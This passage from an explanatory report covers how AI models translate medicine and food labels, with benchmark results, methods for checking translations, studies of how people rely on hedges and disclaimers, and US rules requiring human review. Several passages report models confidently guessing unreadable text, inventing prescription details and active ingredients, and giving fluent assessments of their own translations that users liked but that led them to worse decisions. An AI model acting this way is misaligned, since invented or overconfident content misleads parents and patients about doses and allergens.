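It isn't known how often pictures prevent mistakes like these. Lv and colleagues didn't run the same model with and without the picture.

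### How well models translate images

The benchmark has 2,228 images in 22 languages, covering ten areas of life, such as dining, healthcare and safety. Each of 12 multimodal models received an image and a target language, and returned a translation as text. Another model then judged the translation against criteria written for that image.

Each criterion lists content that the translation must include and errors that it must not make. One forbidden error reduces the criterion's score to zero. Otherwise the score is the share of required items that the translation includes:

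q = 0 if there is a forbidden error; otherwise q = items met ÷ items required

The score for the whole image is a weighted average, where the weight w is 3 for core criteria, 2 for supporting ones and 1 for minor ones:

score = 100 × Σ(w × q) ÷ Σw

The translation of the medicine box is scored on three criteria. The core criterion, worth 3 points, covers the quantity, the type of product and the active ingredient. The two supporting criteria, worth 2 points each, cover the manufacturer's name and readable language. A translation that changed 5 grams to 50 but was otherwise perfect would score 100 × (0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 7 = 57. One whose only error was to render the manufacturer's name as a place, which is much less dangerous, would score 71.

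A translation that left out the active ingredient would miss one of the two required items in the core criterion. Unless the judge also counted the omission as a forbidden change, the translation would score 100 × (1.5 + 2 + 2) ÷ 7 = 79. That is slightly higher than the best model's overall average (GPT-6 Astra, 77.63).

The score of 77.63 is an average weighted share of criteria met, and doesn't mean that the model translated 78% of labels safely. The same average could come from many perfect translations and a few terrible ones, or from one small flaw in most of them.

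| Model | Overall | Healthcare | Safety | Dining | Products | From Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.63 | 76.98 | 83.73 | 76.03 | 76.11 | 51.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.20 | 79.52 | 79.12 | 75.62 | 74.57 | 42.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.43 | 74.18 | 77.94 | 71.78 | 65.71 | 43.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.88 | 61.84 | 60.94 | 60.03 | 53.44 | 29.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 19.54 | 23.85 | 27.74 | 12.46 | 17.12 | 8.36 |
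| HY-MT2 (typed text, no image) | 72.82 | 81.67 | 75.42 | 71.05 | 78.02 | – |

The gap between models is large enough to matter to a traveller. Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model of the kind that can run offline on a phone, scores too low for any safety-critical translation.

Burmese was the hardest source language for all six models whose results Lv and colleagues plotted by language. The models seem to have trouble reading it, since GPT-6 Astra scored 50.6 from Burmese into English but 84.7 from English into Burmese. This may be partly because many Burmese letters are near-circles that differ by a small gap or stroke. The Burmese images may also have been harder, or Burmese output may have been judged more leniently. The team couldn't recruit fluent reviewers for every language, and sometimes relied on people who knew a related language and used dictionaries and AI.

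In a check on 440 images, the automatic judges ranked four models in the same order as human annotators, but scored them about two points higher on average. The benchmark doesn't include Somali, Armenian or Haitian Creole, three of the languages with the weakest results in the hospital studies.

Comparing the last row of the table with the others gives an idea of how much reading the text and working out its layout lower a model's score. HY-MT2 is a text translation model from Tencent, where the benchmark's creators also work. It received text that people had already corrected and arranged, and it beat every image model in healthcare and products. But it scored lower than GPT-6 Astra overall, and eight points lower in safety.

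This comparison is imperfect because the models differ in more than their input. A proper test would give GPT-6 Astra both the photo and the typed text. Still, a model that is weaker overall did better on medical images when people had transcribed the text for it, which suggests that reading and layout account for a good part of the remaining errors on those images.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

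An unreadable word is much less dangerous if the assistant says it can't read the word. Models did this well with the random codes. When the text was far too small, none of the seven models read a single code correctly, but they rarely claimed to.

They did worse on ordinary photos. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, always with the option "not enough detail to tell". They then looked at the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from the same photo cut into enlarged tiles. In these cases, the whole photo had most likely lost the detail. The Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail to tell" about half the time. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all these cases, and the Claude models in 5% to 9%.

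Vohra and Xu think the format explains much of the contrast with the codes, since a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. Labels also allow plausible guesses. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that models reading blurry text draw on what usually comes next, such as "Calories" after "Nutrition Facts". In a badly framed photo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly read the fragments "Tid" and "DS" as Tide Pods. Guessing this way is dangerous when a label is unusual, for example when a syrup is double strength.

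A wrong guess can be close enough to go unnoticed. One participant in the survey by Garg and colleagues said an AI tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches.

Models also fill in details that aren't in the source. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models 200 real prescriptions from Indian clinics and a form to complete. When the prescription had nothing for a field, GPT-5.6 left it blank 93% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 79%, with the other two in between. This kind of error is more likely with a form than with a plain request to translate. But a parent's question can create the same kind of blank, such as how many days to give a medicine when the label gives no duration.

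The models attempted 76% to 81% of the fields where the handwriting was hard to read but a person could make it out, and earned 58% to 63% of the available credit on the ones they attempted. Somil and colleagues count a blank in such a field as a miss. That makes sense for digitising records, but a parent about to measure a dose is better off with a blank and a request for a closer photo than with a bad guess.

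An automatic check on photo quality may not solve the problem. The phone system Jayaraman studied prompted users for a new photo when its average confidence in the text fell below 87%. The published rates imply that it accepted 15 of the 22 photos in which the text recognition had lost a drug's name, and rejected six of the 27 in which the names were readable. One garbled line hardly changes an average over a whole page, so a check should apply to the lines that matter, such as the drug name and the dose.

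None of these studies tested whether the assistant notices when the end of an ingredient list is missing. A list cropped after a whole word, such as "salt", looks complete, unlike one that stops in the middle of a word.

### Products named from memory

Sometimes the reader sends only a product's name and asks whether it's safe. The assistant may well have information about the product, but that information could describe an old recipe or a version sold in another country.

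Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026), in *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, tested this kind of memory. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-4, without web browsing) to recommend products free of 30 substances that cause allergic skin reactions. They requested 2,250 recommendations in all, and dermatologists looked up the ingredients of each product that ChatGPT named:

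| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free of the allergen | 1,782 | 79.2% |
| Contained the allergen | 40 | 1.8% |
| Contained a related substance that could cause a reaction | 45 | 2.0% |
| Ingredients couldn't be found | 195 | 8.7% |
| No specific product named | 188 | 8.4% |

Of the 1,867 products whose ingredients the dermatologists could check, 85 (4.6%) were unsuitable. The errors were concentrated in a few categories. Nine of the 15 hair dyes that ChatGPT recommended as free of para-phenylenediamine, a common hair-dye chemical, contained it.

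The model is old and the study didn't cover food, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current assistant answering a question about peanuts. A current assistant can also search the web, but even a correct page may describe a different version of the product from the one in the reader's hand. Phadungsaksawasdi and colleagues advise patients to check the current label.

Models also make mistakes when they recall facts about medicines from memory. In the prescription test by Somil and colleagues, models had to supply each drug's active ingredient, which doctors there rarely write down. The models invented an average of 0.7 to 1.0 medication details per prescription, depending on the model, and most of these were wrong active ingredients. When the assistant adds an active ingredient to a translation, it should copy the name from the pack if it is printed there.

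### When a photograph adds information

Suppose the assistant is torn between two possibilities, A and B. A photo changes the odds between them like this:

odds after the photo = odds before × P(photo | A) ÷ P(photo | B)

P(photo | A) is the chance of getting that photo if A is true. If the reader types "give 5 twice a day", A might be that the dose is in millilitres and B that it is in teaspoons. A clear photo showing "5 ml" is very likely under A and very unlikely under B, so it settles which unit is meant. A curry looks the same whether it was cooked in peanut oil or sunflower oil, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and a photo of it doesn't change the odds.

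A photo is therefore worth asking for only if the missing fact would show up in it.

| What the reader sends | What is uncertain | What a photo can add |
|---|---|---|
| Text copied by hand | Skipped lines, confused characters | The exact wording, if the whole panel is visible |
| A product name | Version, country and current recipe | The label of the pack in the reader's hand |
| A dose with no unit | Millilitres, drops, teaspoons or tablets | The printed unit and the markings on the measuring spoon |
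| An ambiguous word, such as *nuez* | Which meaning applies | The manufacturer's address, nearby text or a picture |
| A question about a restaurant dish | Hidden ingredients and shared pans | Possibly a visible peanut, but never proof that there are none |
| A complete label with no trace notice | Undeclared traces | Nothing |
| A clear photo of ambiguous wording | What the writer meant | Nothing, unless another part of the label explains it |

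In the last three rows, asking for a photo would waste the reader's time and could falsely reassure them. A menu or a packet from the kitchen might help with the restaurant dish, but a picture of the plate can't show what went into the sauce. The reader has to ask the staff, and the assistant can write the question in the staff's language.

When a photo is unclear, the assistant may not need a new one. Cutting the photo into as many as nine tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models that Vohra and Xu tested. If the assistant can crop images, it should zoom in on the relevant panel first and ask for another photo only if the text is still illegible or out of frame.

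### What to ask for

"Please send a clearer photo" is a poor request because it doesn't tell the reader what went wrong. A blind participant in the survey by Garg and colleagues complained that tools report a bad photo without explaining what to do about it: "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

A reader who doesn't know the language may also be unable to find the ingredient list. The assistant can describe where it usually is, for example in the small print near the barcode. Better still, it can show the heading, such as 原材料名 on a Japanese food label, so the reader can match it by shape.

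The panels to ask for depend on the product:

| Product | What the photos should show |
|---|---|
| Medicine | The name, strength and active ingredient; the full directions and warnings; any pharmacy sticker; the markings on the spoon, cup or syringe |
| Food | The ingredient list from its heading to its last word; any allergen notice near it; both labels if an importer's sticker covers part of the original; the outer bag if the item came from a multipack |
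| Cleaning product or other chemical | The product name; the hazard symbols and the text beside them; the instructions for diluting it; the first-aid advice |

To photograph a flat panel, the reader should hold the phone parallel to the label, move in until the panel nearly fills the frame, and tap the text to focus. The panel's edges should stay visible so that the assistant can tell whether the list is complete. Tilting a shiny packet slightly away from the light removes the glare.

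A bottle needs several photos. The reader can turn it a little between photos so that each one repeats a few words from the one before, which the assistant can match when it joins the text. If two photos don't overlap, the assistant should ask for a photo of the missing strip rather than guess what was on it.

The assistant might ask the parent with the syrup, "I can read the medicine's name, but the right side of the dosing table is cut off. Could you take a close-up of the whole table, including the row of headings at the top, and a second photo of the measuring cup?" If the bottle has a pharmacy sticker, the parent can cover the child's name with a finger, as long as it doesn't hide the directions.

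## Checking a translation without knowing the language, and how people respond to warnings

An assistant can read every word on a label and still mistranslate one. People can check for such mistakes with several methods that don't require anyone who knows both languages. Each method produces a signal, such as a score or a second English text, and someone has to decide what to do about it. Researchers have tested both the signals and people's decisions, but mostly with writers like the nurse, who can read the source, and much less with readers like the parent.

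### Quality estimation

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a correct version. Developers collect translations that people have rated or corrected, and train a program to predict the rating or amount of correction from the source and the translation alone. The program can then score new translations.

A score alone means little to a nurse. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) turned scores from a program called COMET-QE, which run from −1 to 1, into labels. They chose the cut-offs using a bilingual physician's judgements of 125 sentences. They labelled translations scoring above 0.101 as consistent with the source's meaning, those from 0.072 to 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as keeping only some of it. The middle band covers about 1.5% of the scale, so a tiny change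 in score could move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

They then applied the labels to 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions, which Google Translate had put into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians rated the same translations:

| Quality estimation label | Sentences | Inadequate translations | At least moderate clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the source | 14 | 4 | 2 |
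| Most of the meaning kept | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning kept | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nine of the 28 translations (32%) carried at least a moderate risk, compared with two of the 14 that had the best label (14%). The label is informative, but a one-in-seven chance of a risky error is far too high for dosing instructions. Both percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers picked sentences that were hard to translate.

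COMET-QE gave its worst label to the one translation that the physicians considered life-threatening. It gave the middle label to both translations they rated highly significant, the next most serious category. Programs like this learn to predict general quality, so, like the similarity scores in the 2026 four-model study, they can miss small changes in wording that greatly change the treatment.

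### Back-translation

Back-translation gives the nurse a second English text to compare with the original, instead of a score. The nurse can often see from the comparison that a sentence is missing, or that a drug or number has changed.

The weakness of translating the text back into English is that the result combines the mistakes of both translations. The second translation can add an error of its own, which makes a good translation look bad. It can also hide an error in the patient's copy by correcting it. If a drug name is garbled in the patient's copy but still resembles the real one, the system may well turn it back into the correct English name, because that is the most likely word in a sentence about medicine.

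Back-translation can also reassure people too much. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people booked a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Using back-translation made them much more confident in their messages but didn't improve the translations.

The parent with the syrup can't use back-translation, because it would turn the English translation back into the language of the label, which the parent can't read. The assistant could still run it in the background and compare the result with the printed text.

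### AskQE, worked on a dosing sentence

Comparing two long English texts takes concentration, and it's easy to overlook one changed word. AskQE, a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) introduced in *ASKQE*, reduces the comparison to short answers. It has four steps:

1. One LLM lists the facts stated in the source, and a second program discards any that the source contradicts.
2. Another LLM writes questions about the source, guided by the remaining facts.
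3. The same LLM answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
4. The program compares each pair of answers. A difference suggests a translation error.

Take an invented instruction: "Give 5 ml every 4 hours if needed, but no more than 5 doses in 24 hours." Suppose the translation gets the limit wrong, and the back-translation ends "but at least 5 doses in 24 hours". AskQE might produce these questions:

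| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should you give each time? | 5 ml | 5 ml | 1.00 |
| How often can you give it? | Every 4 hours | Every 4 hours | 1.00 |
| How many doses can you give in 24 hours? | No more than 5 | At least 5 | 0.29 |

One way to measure the overlap between two answers is a statistic called F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the first answer + words in the second answer)

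The two answers in the last row are four and three words long and share only "5", so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ 7 = 0.29. The average for the whole sentence is (1 + 1 + 0.29) ÷ 3 = 0.76.

That average would hide the error. When Ki and colleagues ran AskQE on biomedical texts, translations in the mildest error category averaged 0.74 and those with a critical error averaged 0.69. The dangerous translation above scores better than a typical harmless one. But a nurse who saw the table would spot the problem at once, so an assistant should show the answers that differ as well as the average.

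AskQE can only find errors that its questions cover. If the translation had also dropped "if needed", none of these three questions would have revealed it, and a child might get the medicine around the clock. The method also shares the weakness of back-translation, since an error that disappears when the text is translated back into English will not change the answers. In tests with deliberate errors, it had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small".

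Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions to accept or reject each biomedical translation, and compared them with the judgements of professional translators. AskQE's decisions matched those judgements 75.75% of the time. The figure was 68.85% for a score based on back-translation and 63.77% for a newer relative of COMET-QE.

AskQE's lead may be less impressive than it looks. The researchers also tried counting mismatched answers, and a rule with a threshold of five was right 74.19% of the time. AskQE generated only 3.4 questions per text on average, so this rule can't have rejected many translations. Accepting nearly every translation would therefore probably have scored about 74% on this test. This is an inference from the published figures, but it suggests that AskQE is more useful for showing a person where to look than for deciding whether to accept a translation.

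### Comparing several translations

Even without knowing the label's language, the parent can also have two or three systems translate it and compare the results. If one translation gives the dose as 5 ml and another as 15 ml, at least one is wrong. The parent can't tell which from the comparison, but now knows to ask a pharmacist about that line.

Carpuat and colleagues cite several studies in which people already used a second tool to understand the first one's errors and to follow the text better. They suggest that translation apps could show two versions automatically.

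Systems that learn from much the same text tend to have trouble with the same words, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct than it would be if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two systems that each mistranslated a given phrase 5% of the time would both get it wrong only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

There is evidence of this from a distant field, ancient medicine. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten came from a theoretical work and ten from a book of drug recipes that had no published English translation. Specialists marked every error without knowing which model had made it. By their strictest standard, a translation failed if it contained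 a single critical error.

On the drug recipes, Claude and ChatGPT each failed six of ten passages and Gemini failed five. If the failures had been independent, all three would have failed on the same passage about twice (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18% of passages). They did so at least four times.

Models that fail on the same passage may make different mistakes. Three models might each mistranslate the name of an obscure mineral differently, and comparing their translations would then expose the problem. The failure rates don't show how often the wrong translations agreed, so it's safest to treat disagreement as a clear warning and agreement as mild reassurance.

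### Rare words as a warning sign

In the Galen study, a high share of rare words in the original text was also a warning sign of a bad translation, and this share can be measured without translating the text. Zainaldin and colleagues counted a word as rare if it occurred fewer than 50 times in a collection of ten million words of ancient Greek. Rare words made up 41% and 43% of the two drug passages that all three models translated disastrously, and no more than 24% of any other passage.

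Across the ten drug passages, the correlation between rare words and translation quality was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Without the two extreme passages, it was −0.71 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051). The study therefore shows that a very high density of rare words is dangerous, but it provides weaker evidence about moderate differences.

The errors fit this explanation. Of the 57 critical errors in the drug passages, 20 concerned mineral compounds and 15 plants. Some of the Greek terms puzzle scholars too, but many have a simple English equivalent that the models failed to produce.

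An automatic score would have given little warning. The researchers used a version of COMET that compares a translation with an expert's. A ChatGPT translation with 13 critical errors scored 73.3 out of 100, only three points below the average for the drug book.

An assistant could apply the same idea to a label by looking up how often each word occurs in ordinary text in that language. It is unclear whether this would work, because modern drug names are far better documented than Galen's minerals. Almost every medicine label contains a rare word, so the check should flag the word rather than the whole label. It would also miss errors in common words, like the one with "hold" in "hold the kidney medicine".

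For doubtful terms, Zainaldin and colleagues suggest that a model could spell the original word in the reader's alphabet and add its best guess at its meaning in brackets, as human translators of Galen already do. A label should also keep the original spelling, as it should for drug names.

### How physicians used the checks

Mehandru and colleagues tested two of these checks with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians first saw each of the 28 sentences with only its Chinese translation and decided whether they would give it to a patient who reads only Chinese. Then they went through the sentences again, 30 of them with the quality estimation labels and 35 with back-translations.

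The main measure added the physician's confidence, from 1 to 5, for each correct decision and subtracted it for each wrong one, so final scores could range from −100 to 100. A physician who was right 60% of the time and always 4 out of 5 confident would score 16. Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

On the riskiest translations, the result was the reverse:

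| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
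| An opioid painkiller, with a warning about alcohol and driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Nearly half of the physicians who saw the antibiotics translation, which was labeled as keeping most of the meaning, would have given it to the patient. A fifth would have given the patient the epilepsy instruction, even with the worst possible label.

Quality estimation did better overall because it helped physicians recognise good translations, which made up 15 of the 28. Physicians who saw back-translations caught more bad translations but approved fewer good ones. The measure counts both mistakes equally, although they matter differently to a patient. Rejecting a good translation may mean a long wait or going home with instructions in English, while approving a bad one may mean taking the wrong dose of an antibiotic. For lines about medication, the results in the table therefore support using back-translation.

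When asked afterwards about feedback, the physicians most wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was right, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that made sense medically.

### Which feedback helped people without medical training

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four kinds of feedback. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and showed them 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half of the translations were safe to share with a neighbour and half needed review by someone bilingual. The participants decided once without help and again with one kind of feedback:

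| Feedback | Correct final decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect words highlighted in the Spanish | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| A short assessment written by an LLM | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| AskQE's table of questions and answers | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Guessing would have been right half the time. People did significantly better with the table of answers than with the highlights or the LLM's assessment, but the table's lead over back-translation could be due to chance. Even with the table, people got almost a quarter of the decisions wrong. Every group except the one with the LLM's assessment was better at approving safe translations than at catching unsafe ones.

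The LLM's assessment led people to abandon more correct decisions than any other feedback, yet they rated it 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as back-translation and the table. This is the most worrying result for an assistant that comments on its own work, because a fluent explanation of why its translation is sound may please the user without making the decision any safer.

The highlights were at a disadvantage because they marked words that the participants couldn't read. Ki and colleagues point out that readers of the target language would understand the highlighted text, but back-translation wouldn't suit them. They didn't test such readers, so the ranking in the table applies to the nurse and not to the parent.

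### What readers of a translation notice

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied people in the parent's position. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They saw four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. The second and third translations each contained an error.

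In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs". One picture showed a floor covered in writing and the other showed handwritten notes on a wall. Visitors with little or no Spanish made more wrong choices when the error was misleading like this. Errors did not significantly affect people's confidence.

Visitors who knew no Spanish rated faulty translations about the same as correct ones. This held even for clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed when the researchers tested the material. This group had only 63 visitors, split between three types of error, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives no reason to think the parent would catch a wrong dose by reading carefully.

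Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they had no strategy for checking them, not because they were sure the translations were right. If so, telling the parent that translations can be wrong adds little unless the assistant also explains what to do about it.

Highlighting seems to help when people can read the highlighted text. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people French recordings with English machine translations. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a program then used the resulting text to answer a question. Participants earned points if the answer was correct but lost some for each sentence they sent.

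The program answered 70% of the questions correctly when suspect words were highlighted, compared with 65% without any help. But the people who saw highlights earned the fewest points (39 on average, against 47), because they tended to send back whatever was highlighted. Whether that is a failure depends on how much work the extra checking takes. Asking a pharmacist about one unnecessary line takes a parent a few minutes, but if half the label is highlighted, the parent may give up.

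These results come from only 15 people per group. The highlighting program also had the correct English transcript, which no assistant would have, so an assistant's highlights would be less accurate.

People adjust their opinions when they see information about translation quality. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, Hindi speakers lowered their usability ratings by 0.40 points after seeing this information, and a US group lowered theirs by 0.19. The larger drop among Hindi speakers was appropriate because they had received poorer translations.

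### How the wording of uncertainty changes reliance

An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
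| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only four people and could easily be chance, unlike the gap between "not sure" and "certain".

People relied on an answer about two thirds of the time even when it came with a phrase that stated no confidence, such as "I would answer", so a parent may take a plain translation as a fairly confident one. A general "I'm not sure" seems to make people discard the whole answer. If the assistant doubts only the storage instructions but puts "I'm not sure" at the top, the parent may also ignore a correctly translated dose.

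Adding an explanation doesn't solve the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When answers cited sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. On a label, the closest thing to a source is the original wording, which the parent can find on the bottle and show to someone.

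### Whether a general disclaimer helps

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a similar notice on 400 people. Participants answered two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Much of the advice was deliberately wrong, including half of it on the reasoning questions.

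One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. Others saw it with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out, and a control group saw the plain advice. The researchers compared how often people followed good and bad advice:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally, so they can't tell them apart. Of the three changes, only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly on the reasoning questions. On the jar task, it made people move less towards the advice in general, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the disclaimer and the plain advice on either task.

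The difference between the tasks may be due to what people could check. A reasoning question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a reader reminded to verify the answer can do so. Nobody can count the hidden beans in a photo of a jar. A parent with a foreign label can check even less, because they have no independent estimate of the dose. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, a general disclaimer would do little for the parent except lower their trust in every translation, including the correct ones.

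Repeated exposure would probably weaken the disclaimer's effect further. Each participant saw it at most four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. The Spanish machine translations in the Seattle trial had a 7% error rate. At that rate, a notice under every passage would be a false alarm more than nine times out of ten.

Of the three changes, highlighting affected reliance the least. It marked text to which the model had assigned a low probability, which often means only that there were several good ways to phrase something. An assistant that highlighted its translation this way might mark a harmless choice between "take" and "swallow" and leave a wrong number unmarked.

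### What a useful hedge contains

These experiments suggest that a hedge should name the doubtful phrase, give its possible meanings and tell the reader how to find out which one is correct. None of them tested such a hedge on people reading a translated label, so this recommendation is an inference.

Suppose an English label reads "Apply one patch biweekly", and the reader has asked for it in Spanish. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. The assistant could write, in Spanish:

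"The label tells you to apply one patch 'biweekly'. This English word can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. Ask the pharmacy which is right before you put on the second patch."

The reader can find the quoted word on the box and point to it at the pharmacy. Quoting it also meets the physicians' request to know where the error might be, without casting doubt on the rest of the translation as a general "I'm not sure" would.

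Giving both meanings of "biweekly" lets the reader see that one leads to four times as many patches as the other. The English speakers in the COVID-19 study made better decisions when they could compare two answers than when the feedback only highlighted suspect words. Each meaning should describe what the reader would do, since a grammatical explanation wouldn't help.

The action matters most for people like the museum visitors, who couldn't check a translation themselves. "Consult a professional" is too vague because it leaves out what to ask and how urgently. Here the first patch is the same under either meaning, so the reader can start treatment and has a few days to ask. If the doubt were about the size of a child's first dose, the assistant would have to tell the parent to ask before giving any.

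The assistant can find doubtful phrases in the background by translating the line a second time with another model, comparing the doses and drug names, and looking for rare terms. It should do this for every line about a dose, an allergen or a hazard, since readers tend to assume that a translation given without caveats is a confident one.

The assistant should also use few hedges, because people acted on nearly everything highlighted for them and may stop reading if too much is highlighted. It should hedge a doubtful phrase if the possible meanings would lead the reader to act differently. If it can't tell whether a syrup's flavour is mandarin or tangerine, it can pick one, unless the reader has an allergy that makes the difference matter.

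## Human review of machine translations

A qualified translator can compare a machine translation with the source and correct the mistakes, a process called post-editing. American hospitals must arrange this for many of the machine translations they use. Families who translate on their own phones usually don't have a translator check the result.

### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the detailed rules. The one on translation is section 92.201 of title 45, which appears online as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. If a provider uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when any of these is true:

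- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Dosing instructions meet the second condition and often the third. A notice that the clinic will close early on Friday probably meets none of them.

The translation-industry news site Slator reports in *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* that HHS defined machine translation as automated, text-based and instant translation without a qualified human translator. This definition covers LLMs as well as Google Translate. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant that turns a nurse's rough notes directly into finished Somali instructions, since no English version of those instructions exists.

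The rule binds nearly every health-care organisation in the country. Youdelman and de Kervor's guide *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (2024, updated December 2025) lists hospitals, clinics, doctors' offices, nursing homes and insurers that receive federal funds. It defines a qualified translator as someone who writes both languages well, knows the specialised vocabulary, adds and omits nothing, and keeps patients' information confidential, so a nurse who grew up speaking Spanish doesn't qualify on that basis alone.

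HHS's Office for Civil Rights can investigate a provider that breaks the rule, and patients can sometimes sue. When judging a case, the office must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient.

### Whether the rule still applies

The review requirement was in the regulation's text on 20 July 2026, despite several changes in federal policy that might suggest otherwise.

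In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 rules, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.201 isn't among the affected provisions HHS lists in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

President Trump made English the country's official language in March 2025. That July, the Department of Justice urged federal agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and to use AI where they still needed translations, as Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported. A hospital can't cite this policy as a reason to skip a human translator, because the policy applies to federal agencies and, as KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* explains, an executive order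 can't overturn a regulation.

A July 2026 change in how HHS enforces Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by national origin, which can include language, in federally funded programmes. HHS announced that it would no longer enforce Title VI against "disparate impact", meaning practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to do so. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. Section 1557's duty to review translations therefore still applies, and its wording does not depend on intent. But Section 1557 borrows some of its enforcement procedures from Title VI, so a hospital might now argue that an unreviewed translation was an oversight and not discrimination. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

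### Why the rule doesn't reach a family at home

The rule doesn't apply to a parent who photographs a syrup label, because the parent is not a health-care provider. It also doesn't bind the company behind the assistant merely because someone uses the assistant to translate a label.

Whether a machine translation needs human review depends on who uses it to communicate. If a nurse pastes discharge instructions into a consumer chatbot and hands the family the result, the hospital has used machine translation and needs a translator to review the result. The same is presumably true if a chatbot on the hospital's own website translates patients' instructions for them.

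A hospital must take reasonable steps to give each patient meaningful access, and the language help it provides must be free, accurate and timely. Handing over an English sheet and suggesting a phone app doesn't meet this duty, though a patient may refuse the hospital's help and use an app instead.

For food labels, the Codex rule requires an importer's sticker to match the original label but lets the importer decide how to ensure that it does. A shopper who can't read the original can't tell when the sticker doesn't match.

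### How good post-edited translations are

The best evidence on post-editing comes from Brewster and colleagues, who tested edited as well as unedited ChatGPT-4o translations. Professional linguists corrected the model's translations of the same 20 discharge instructions in all six languages, and other linguists from the same company translated the English from scratch. The 42 raters saw the versions in random order beside the English, without knowing how each was produced.

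| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of the post-edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | Similar to professional |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | Better |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | Better |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | Similar |
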